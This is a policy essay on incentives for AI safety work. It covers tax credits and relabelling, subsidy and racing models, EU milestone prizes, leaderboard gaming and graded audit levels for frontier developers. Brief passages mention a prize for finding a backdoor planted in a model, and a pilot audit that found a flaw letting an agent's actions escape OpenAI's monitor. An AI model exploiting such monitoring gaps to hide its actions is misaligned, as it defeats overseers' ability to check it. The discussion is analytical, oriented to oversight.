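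Besides the tax credit, the law gave developers seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease, which can be worth far more than the credit. The AI proposals offer developers nothing comparable, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would require them to publish their findings. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) found that the increase in new clinical trials lasted for the more common of the rare diseases but was temporary for the rarest. A credit seems to work best where research is already close to profitable, so a safety credit might produce plenty of research on reliability, which customers want, and much less on dangers that no customer pays to avoid.

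Companies also found ways to qualify that Congress had not intended. A drug usually qualifies if it treats a disease that fewer than 200,000 Americans have. Kaiser Health News found in 2017 that more than 70 of the approved orphan drugs had first been sold to the mass market, including the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira. Their makers had also tested them on a rare disease, which can help patients but costs less than inventing a drug. In March 2020, Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19 because the United States still had fewer than 200,000 cases. It gave up the status within days, after a public outcry.

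Gilead's retreat supports Arbel's view that companies fear for their reputations. But the outcry was possible because the government publishes a list of orphan drugs. American tax returns are confidential, so nobody outside the IRS would see a doubtful claim for the safety research credit unless the law required companies to disclose it.

Arbel also wants a presidential medal for AI safety, modelled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which carries no cash. He cites an analysis for NIST by the economists Link and Scott, which put the award programme's benefits at about 820 times its costs. They based the estimate on a survey of organisations that had applied for the award. Organisations apply when they expect to benefit. Some would have improved their management without an award to aim for, but the survey could not show how many.

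Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake because no company can consistently top a public leaderboard without real technical achievement. But companies can still improve their chances by trying many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4.

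The precedent closest to safety is the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Member workplaces get a flag and a place on OSHA's website, and Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. But a workplace generally needs below-average injury rates to join at the top level. Suppose half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, for an average of four. If only the safer half can join, members will have half the average rate when they join, before the programme has prevented any injuries.

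Some members may have become safer in order to qualify. To find out, OSHA would need to compare them with similar sites that didn't apply. The GAO criticised the agency in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) for not assessing the programme's effect, and found that some sites remained members with injury rates above their industry's average. An AI safety award would face the same difficulty, because the most careful developers would apply first and their good record would look like an effect of the award.

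### Relabelling

Relabelling means reporting existing spending under a heading that earns a subsidy. Arbel wants outside attestation and audits to guard against this, but he thinks elaborate schemes to divert a safety subsidy into capability research would be "economically irrational". He argues that companies already have strong reasons to spend on capabilities, that the subsidies would be modest, and that getting caught would hurt companies' reputations.

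This addresses the worry that companies will divert research, but the main worry is that they will relabel it. A company that relabels carries on with the research it had planned, and its accountants record some of it as safety research. If it relabels $100 million of spending, a 25% credit brings in $25 million. That would easily cover the cost of the paperwork, even if the credit were small compared with the company's total budget.

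The best evidence comes from a Chinese tax cut studied in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). From 2008, companies that qualified as high-tech paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. One condition was to spend at least a set share of sales on research, which was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

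Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a pre-tax profit of 20 million and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs to raise its research spending to 9 million, or 3%. If it spends the extra 1.5 million on worthless research, its pre-tax profit falls to 18.5 million, but its after-tax profit rises from 15 million to about 15.7 million. If it instead relabels 1.5 million of office costs as research, its after-tax profit rises to 17 million.

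Chen and colleagues found that companies bunched just above the thresholds. To see how much of the research was real, they relied on the fact that Chinese accounts list research as a kind of administrative expense. When a company relabels other administrative expenses as research, those expenses fall and the total stays the same, whereas real research raises the total. Just above the thresholds, reported research jumped and other administrative expenses dropped. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

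If the share were the same for an AI safety credit, the government would pay 25 cents for every 76 cents of real safety work, or about 33 cents per dollar. That loss would be tolerable if developers would not have done most of the real work without the credit. The share might well be higher for AI, because safety and capability research overlap much more than research and office rent do. Training on human ratings made chatbots both safer and more useful, so a developer could truthfully call it alignment research. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general ability. On the other hand, the IRS would have only a few large developers to audit.

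Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold works better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common. A threshold pays only the companies that reach it, whereas an ordinary credit rewards every company from the first relabelled yuan. That is a reason to require a large increase in safety spending before paying anything. The American proposal sets its threshold at any increase over the previous year, so a company could cross it by relabelling a single salary.

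Besides relabelling, such a scheme could run into other problems. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also raises leakage, the question of who ultimately bears a tax or gains from a subsidy, and reduced innovation. It concludes that each tax measure has to match a specific harm.

### What a subsidy would do in the market for AI products

Even if all the spending were real, its effect would depend on who received the money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer isn't directly harmed, but it can charge more for a safer model.

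The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes before competing with the others for customers. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because the bargained fee captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

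When the agencies do some safety training themselves, the total amount is

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the cost of one unit of safety training to an agency, b is how much accidents add to its costs, A is how strongly its profits depend on its costs, and β is how fast accidents fall as training increases. A subsidy lowers λ. If β is 1 and the government pays a quarter of the cost, K rises by about 15%.

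Suppose an agency was buying 100 units of safety training at $1 each, and the developer's own contribution was negligible. With the subsidy, the agency buys 115.5 units. The government pays $28.90 and the agency pays $86.60, down from $100. The government has therefore spent $28.90 to get $15.50 of extra safety training, and only 13% of the subsidised work is additional. Tsoy finds that subsidies raise safety investment and profits, while fines and compulsory audits raise investment but reduce profits. Subsidies need public money, however, and in this example much of it replaces what the agency would have spent.

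The formula doesn't include the developer's costs. If the government subsidises the developer instead, the developer does more safety training and the agencies cut theirs by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. The total rises only if the subsidy is large enough that the developer alone does more than the total the agencies would want, or if the agencies were doing none to begin with. A research credit for developers could therefore pay for a lot of visible safety work without making chatbots safer.

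This applies to ordinary errors, where someone in the market pays for the accident. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Travel agencies have no reason to train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, so a subsidy to the developer would not displace any work of theirs on that kind of danger.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the risk of disaster directly. Developers in the model race to build a new AI system, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would cost every developer the prize. The model can show what happens when a government makes computing cheaper.

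A developer that spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety gets

performance p = B × X_p^β and safety s = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

The number s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 10% chance of disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β (not the same β as in Tsoy's model) measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power. The key number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

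If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve from 9 to about 10.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 8.5%. If θ is 2, the odds worsen to about 6.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 13.6%. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing improves safety only if α is greater than θβ, meaning that extra safety spending reduces the risk by more than extra performance increases it.

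Subsidising only the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival cuts corners to keep up with a stronger competitor, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. In an example where one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, subsidising the less careful one increases safety however large θ is. The subsidy gives it a lead, so it can slow down, and the careful one doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

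The result changes if the difference between the developers is extreme. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising its rival is better. An enormous subsidy to any single developer also works, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. That conclusion assumes a more powerful system isn't worth more to the winner. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of numbers but did not prove them for every case.

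A model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, gives a more hopeful result, in which a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. The two results can both be right, because a subsidy makes the careful company a stronger competitor, while a commitment to go slowly makes it a weaker one. Extra resources can also improve safety in this model when there are few competitors, so the researchers suggest combining support with limits on the number of companies.

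The proposed credits would pay for safety research rather than computing in general, which ought to make them safer than the subsidies in the 2023 model. This advantage shrinks if a developer claims the credit for research it would have done anyway, because it can then spend the money on anything. A company short of cash might well spend it on improving performance.

### Rebound in AI development

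Even if a tax credit pays only for real, additional safety work, rebound can offset part of its effect. Once a model is safer, the developer may release it sooner or build a more powerful one that would previously have seemed too risky.

The compute-pricing model shows how this could happen. With α and β again at 0.5, θ at 1.5 and an initial 10% chance of disaster, suppose a credit leads the developer to double its safety spending. If nothing else changes, the chance of disaster falls to 7.3%. If the developer also puts 50% more computing power into performance, the chance is 9.6%, so most of the improvement is lost. If it instead doubles its spending on performance, the chance rises to 11.7%, higher than before the credit.

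*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how strongly developers would react. It considers three companies competing during the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, so each company weighs that benefit against the commercial advantage of speed. When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains, so a month of delay can remove less of it. The commercial advantage of speed stays the same, so the companies go faster.

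In Gan's baseline, the companies put half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies don't react, the chance falls to 63%. If they do react, they raise the share for capability research to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, this shift toward capability research cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

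More safety research has a similar effect. If every company has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the companies raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, it would be about 6% with the 5% safety share and 4% with the 25% share. In this model, limiting capability research reduces the risk far more than extra safety work does, and it stops companies from using the safety gains to race faster.

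These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that the companies initially put half their computing power into capability research. The companies in the model also can't choose how much safety work they do, which is what a tax credit is supposed to influence. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and even by these figures at least two-thirds of the safety gain would remain.

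### Paying only when a safety target is met

Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 model, that changing the price of computing for some or all developers doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes his follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, which compares three alternatives: a subsidy for safety research alone, a subsidy for developers that meet a safety target, and a penalty for those that miss it. All three generally do better than cheaper computing. The target-based subsidy and the penalty can do much better than the research subsidy on both cost and safety.

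Under the target-based subsidy, an auditor certifies a developer's spending plans if they will achieve the required level of safety. The developer then gets a subsidy on all its spending, including spending on performance. The auditor assesses how safe the developer will be after receiving the money, so a careful company can't collect the subsidy and then use it to compete at the expense of safety. Its less careful rivals can also apply, which gives them a reason to become safer instead of neglecting safety to keep up.

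A target also deals with the rebound in which a developer builds something more powerful. In the earlier example, the credit doubled safety spending and the developer then doubled its spending on performance, which left an 11.7% chance of disaster. If the subsidy required a chance below 8%, the developer would lose it, but it would still receive a credit based on spending in full.

Developers might welcome penalties, because each may prefer a race in which everyone is careful but be afraid to slow down while the others can gain by taking risks. A large enough penalty removes that gain for all of them.

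Jensen's auditor can see how safe a developer will be, but a real auditor has only test scores. A developer can raise those through luck or preparation, and no score can confirm an 8% chance of disaster. A target also encourages developers to stop improving once they are just above it, as refrigerator makers did. Targets would work best for failures common enough to count after release, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice.

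Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers is a partial substitute, since the government would pay first and check the result later. As with fines for cheating on product labels, how well it deters developers depends on how likely the government is to notice a failure and trace it to them. For example, a 10% chance of losing a $25 million credit would not on its own justify spending $5 million on a safety measure. Even a much larger repayment might do little to deter the worst disasters, because the company might no longer exist to pay.

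## The proposed European prizes for safety milestones

Recovering a tax credit after something goes wrong is difficult. A prize avoids part of this problem because the government pays nothing until a developer has produced the result. The government also doesn't have to decide which spending counts as safety research. Economists call payment for effort "push" funding and payment for results "pull" funding.

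Grants and prizes also differ in who bears the risk of failure. Suppose a project costs €10 million and has a 25% chance of success. With a grant, the government pays €10 million whatever happens. With a prize, the developer pays for the attempt, so it needs a prize of at least €40 million to break even on average. The government's average cost is the same, but the prize discourages developers who know that their chances are poor. A developer that privately expects a 5% chance of success would take the grant, but it would need a prize of €200 million.

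### The ZEW proposal

In *Safe AI Made in the EU* (December 2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, proposed prizes for AI safety. They argue that generative AI needs technological breakthroughs to become safe, but that EU law mostly bans or penalises unsafe AI and EU funding promotes AI in general.

Under their plan, the EU would publish a series of milestones and pay a fixed reward to the first developer whose model reached each one. The other developers could then compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and worth more. Companies and universities could enter and use any method they liked. AI companies have raised billions because they could show investors that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Rehse and colleagues hope that milestones would lead developers to an equally predictable way of improving safety.

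Each milestone would pair a safety measure with a performance measure, so that a developer couldn't win with a model that refused to answer. For example, a developer might have to keep false statements below 1% when users ask for facts, while matching an existing model's general performance.

The safety score would come from adversarial testing, in which some people try to make the model misbehave and others judge whether they succeeded. If the test only looked for forbidden words, a developer could do well by training its model to avoid those words, even if the model still gave harmful answers. Rehse and colleagues expect a group of testers with different approaches to be harder to fool. In a race, though, the testers would also have to try equally hard with every model, or a developer could win because its model was tested less thoroughly.

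The EU does not appear to have adopted the plan. Its closest recent contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, was for proposals to build a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn was announced as the winner in June 2026 and will build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. The European Digital SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* gives the reward as up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. Entrants had to commit to complying with the EU's AI Act, but the contest is push funding aimed at capability, because the winner gets the computing time for its proposal, before it has built anything.

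### Setting the size of the prize

Rehse and colleagues want each reward to be large enough for several developers to compete seriously. If four developers each have a 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%. But each has only about a 17% chance of winning, so each needs a prize of about €58.5 million to justify spending €10 million. The government would pay €40 million on average, equal to the four developers' combined spending.

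The government doesn't know these costs, and developers have a reason to exaggerate them. Rehse and colleagues therefore propose that developers register in advance and that the EU survey a random selection of them. Each surveyed developer would state the smallest reward that would make it try to reach the milestone first, and how much it would pay for an advanced computer chip. The EU would then offer that developer chips at the price named by another developer that had stated a similar minimum reward. This method works only if developers that need larger rewards also value chips more, perhaps because their plans use more computing power.

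Suppose some developers need €20 million and value a chip at €25,000, while others need €60 million and value a chip at €40,000. Each has to buy 1,000 chips. A developer that needs €20 million but claims to need €60 million pays €40,000 each for chips worth €25,000 to it, and loses €15 million. An honest developer breaks even. The purchase has to be compulsory, because developers that could refuse the chips would lose nothing by exaggerating. Rehse and colleagues call a compulsory purchase ideal but don't insist on it.

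Even a compulsory purchase deters developers only from overstating how much they need. A developer that needs €60 million but claims to need €20 million gets its chips for €15,000 less than they are worth to it. If many developers did this, the EU would set the prize too low and nobody would compete for it.

*Honesty via Choice-Matching*, by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, is the source of the method. It requires a second question on which each kind of respondent does best with its own answer. The EU could meet this condition by drawing a random price between zero and €50,000 and making the developer buy only if the price was no higher than the matched developer's valuation.

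| True minimum | Stated minimum | Result at the matched price | Average result at a random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €20 million | Breaks even | Gains €6.25 million |
| €20 million | €60 million | Loses €15 million | Gains €4 million |
| €60 million | €60 million | Breaks even | Gains €16 million |
| €60 million | €20 million | Gains €15 million | Gains €13.75 million |

With the random price, either kind of developer gains an extra €2.25 million by being honest. That may not be enough when there are few bidders. If one developer's exaggeration raised the prize by €10 million and it had a one-in-four chance of winning, exaggerating would earn it €2.5 million on average. The EU could include more chips in the deal, but it might still have too few respondents. Cvitanić and colleagues' original method requires at least two more respondents than there are possible answers, so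 a survey with five ranges of reward needs seven developers. Rehse and colleagues would let the EU restrict the contest to European institutions, but they count very few serious European contenders.

Collusion is a bigger threat. If every developer that needs €20 million says €60 million, and every developer that needs €60 million says €100 million, each is still matched with developers like itself, so nobody is penalized and the prize ends up €40 million too high. Cvitanić and colleagues noticed that respondents could relabel their answers together like this but saw no reason why they would want to. Developers would have a reason if their answers set their own prize. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge the danger and think careful design could reduce it.

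Chips may also be a poor choice for the second question because they have a market price. A developer that can buy a chip elsewhere for €30,000 won't offer €40,000 for it, however much computing power it needs. Rehse and colleagues mention unpublished training data as an alternative, which would be harder to buy elsewhere.

There is little evidence of how people respond to this method in practice. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked about 200 people in Warsaw what they would pay in extra tax for solar panels in public spaces. The researchers told half of them that their answer could affect how much of a 1,000-złoty payment went to planting a forest, based on what people with similar answers had chosen to give. This group said they would pay more for the panels. Nobody knows what the panels were worth to them,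 so the experiment can't show that their answers were more honest. Only 58% of this group said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the others. AI companies could hire economists to explain the rules, but those economists could also look for ways around them.

### Whether Chatbot Arena is hard to game

Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring performance through public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They consider it fairly robust and difficult to game. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57% of their contests.

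Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that several developers, including Meta, tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a developer could gain from luck alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points more than a single version did on average.

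LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It saw no meaningful difference between the scores of the identical copies because their margins of error overlapped. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

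The overlapping margins don't rule out gaming, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of error. LMArena is right that later votes correct the error, but by then a prize for the first developer to reach a score might already have been paid. The EU could prevent this by counting only votes cast after a developer has committed to its final version. LMArena has promised a similar safeguard for cases where a developer tests more than ten versions at once. The site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

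Fresh votes wouldn't help if the developer had trained its model specifically for the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then compared each with one of Meta's models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The copy that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). LMArena replied that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human voters' preferences would change.

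The largest developers have the most data for such training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. Users also repeat questions, and 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

The size of the effect on human votes is still uncertain, but the evidence is strong enough to reject Chatbot Arena as the only performance measure for a large prize. A developer that had trained for the site could hide that its safety work had made the model less useful. The EU would need a second performance test that developers hadn't seen.

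### The vaccine purchase commitment

Rehse and colleagues cite a vaccine programme as evidence that paying for results works. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The pneumococcus bacterium was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. This kind of pledge, called an advance market commitment, guarantees companies a subsidy for a product that meets a published specification.

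Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the scheme and describe it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply doses for no more than $3.50 each and also received a share of the fund. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Tying the money to capacity gave companies a reason to build larger factories instead of collecting the subsidy slowly from small ones.

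By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children the programme was meant to reach had been fully vaccinated. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

How much of this the commitment caused is disputed. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine that the same organisation, Gavi, bought for the same countries without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal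 AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, notes that other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped.

The final evaluation, published by Gavi, credits the commitment with increasing supply and speeding up vaccination, but considers it plausible that demand would have been high anyway. It finds no evidence that the commitment accelerated research on the vaccines already in development. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, is harsher, pointing out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 left an estimated 26 million children born without access to the vaccine.

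The programme is therefore good evidence that paying for results can expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can produce the breakthroughs Rehse and colleagues want. Kremer and colleagues think a commitment for a more distant goal might do more good, but this programme didn't test that.

The vaccine also helps to explain why Rehse and colleagues would rather set rewards too high than too low. Kremer and colleagues calculate that paying $3.50 a dose was better than paying $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part. Overpaying is harder to justify for an AI safety milestone, because a developer may have reached it by gaming the test, whereas an overpriced vaccine still saves lives.

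### Which safety goals could become milestones

A good milestone is a result that the sponsor can specify in advance and check at reasonable cost, and that developers wouldn't achieve as soon without the prize money.

| Goal | Possible milestone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Fewer than 1% false statements on unseen questions | Customers already pay for accuracy |
| Resistance to misuse | Paid testers fail to obtain dangerous instructions in 10,000 hours | The result depends on the testers' skill |
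| Finding hidden behaviour | A research team finds a backdoor that the sponsor planted in a model | Accidental flaws may look different |
| Verifying how companies use chips | A device shows whether a data centre is training a model | Data centres still have to install it |

Rehse and colleagues use factual accuracy as an example, but it tends to improve with general ability, so a developer might win the prize just by releasing its next model. The forum post *AI safety prizes* describes verifying computing use as the most promising category, because experts can specify what they need in technical detail.

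Prizes are much less suitable for research whose outcome nobody can describe beforehand. A study showing that a popular safety method fails could be very valuable but would win no prize. Rare disasters are also hard to turn into milestones. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million failure-free trials that resemble real use.

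A race could also increase substitution. When only the first developer to reach a milestone gets paid, a company can lose the whole reward by finishing a month late, so it has a strong reason to move researchers from unmeasured safety work to the milestone. Companies would probably also lobby for milestones they had nearly reached. Kremer and colleagues warn of similar lobbying over vaccines, because a company with a product close to market has more to gain than one with an early idea.

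### Sharing the winning method

A winner-takes-all prize discourages developers from sharing safety methods before anyone has won, because a company that publishes a promising technique may help a rival finish first. The winner may then keep its technique secret to gain an advantage in competing for the next, larger prize, leaving its competitors' models less safe than they could be.

Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU could require every model developed under the programme to be open source. That would spread the methods, but a company whose model earns €500 million a year wouldn't give it away for a €60 million prize. Anyone who downloaded the model could also try to remove its safeguards. Requiring the winner to publish only the method would cost the company less and avoid this danger.

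Splitting the reward among several developers would leave less for the first to succeed. Kremer and colleagues make this point about distant vaccine targets, although they note that money held back for later suppliers may have helped bring a cheaper Indian vaccine into the programme. The EU could instead pay the winner half the prize when it reached the milestone and the other half when an independent laboratory used the published method to get the same result on a different model. The winner would then have reason to explain its method clearly, and a developer that had only tuned its model to the test would be less likely to collect the second half.

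## Audit levels for AI developers and the question of who pays the auditor

A prize that depends on an independent laboratory repeating the result is only as trustworthy as the laboratory. The same is true of a certificate or tax credit that relies on an outside audit. The auditor needs enough access to find problems and a reason to report them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from the scheme. Brundage used to lead policy work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to be the auditor itself.

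### What an auditor can conclude at each level

In this kind of audit, the auditor uses information the public can't see to check a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | A conclusion it could justify |
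|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents, over some weeks | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2, moderate | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments, over months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its rule for releasing the model |
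| 3, high | All models, training data and safety decisions, over several years | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no large undisclosed training runs |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware itself, and sites inspected at short notice, continuously | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

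Suppose a developer says its models can't help hackers. A level 1 auditor tests the main product and finds nothing alarming, but the developer may have a more capable model that only its own staff use. A level 2 auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that customers get the same model it examined. It can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run. A level 3 auditor would find a large secret run in records of computing use, unless the developer had falsified them. A level 4 auditor assumes the developer will try to falsify them. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to checking compliance with an arms treaty and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

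They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers, and they expected it to be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they thought 2027 was the earliest likely date even with heavy investment. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

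### A high level is not a good grade

The levels measure how confident the auditor can be in its conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. If a level 1 audit of one developer finds no serious problems and a level 3 audit of another finds dangerous weaknesses, the second developer has the higher level and the worse result. The higher level only means the weaknesses are more likely to be real.

Buyers could easily mistake an audit's level for a safety grade, because most labels grade the product. A higher grade on a European energy label means a more efficient washing machine, so "level 3, high assurance" sounds like a safer model than "level 1, limited assurance". Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, so most published audits may well be favourable, which would reinforce the mistake.

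A deep audit of a vague promise can also sound more reassuring than it should. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor could spend months confirming that a company kept a promise that hardly restricted it. That company would satisfy a purchasing rule that required only "a level 2 audit", and so would a company that had failed its audit. The rule has to specify the audit level, the standard the company is audited against and an acceptable conclusion.

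### Audits carried out by late 2026

No published audit appears to carry one of the four labels. Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments reach level 1, and Fortune (2026) describes that level as similar to the outside testing AI companies already use. Rewarding leading developers for reaching level 1 would therefore mostly pay them for something they already do.

The deepest review described publicly took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to technical staff, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched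 the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The access resembled level 2, but the review's three-week length was closer to level 1, and it covered one system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

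OpenAI's later agreements go further. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see training data, records of flagged behaviour and some unreleased models, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but says that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

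### How an audit can become a formality

Brundage and colleagues fear that audits will turn into a checkbox exercise, in which companies satisfy the auditor's list without becoming safer. Rigid standards encourage this, especially in AI, where a standard that takes years to revise will be out of date within months. But if the standards are too loose, companies can look for an auditor who interprets them generously.

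The proposal is to fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and could widen an investigation if they found something unexpected. They would write down in advance what counts as a pass, so that neither side could reinterpret a bad result. Companies would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without permission, and auditors could add marker text to the questions to detect later whether a model had been trained on them. A certificate would expire automatically after an important change, such as giving the model access to a new tool.

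An oversight body would inspect the auditors, partly by having a second auditor repeat the first one's work, and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has supervised American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body needs legislation to have real power, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until it passes, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent reviews of audit quality.

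### When the company chooses its auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank would take a package to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought it did not deserve the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost business at once. Scholl expects competing AI auditors to put speed and cost before safety for the same reason.

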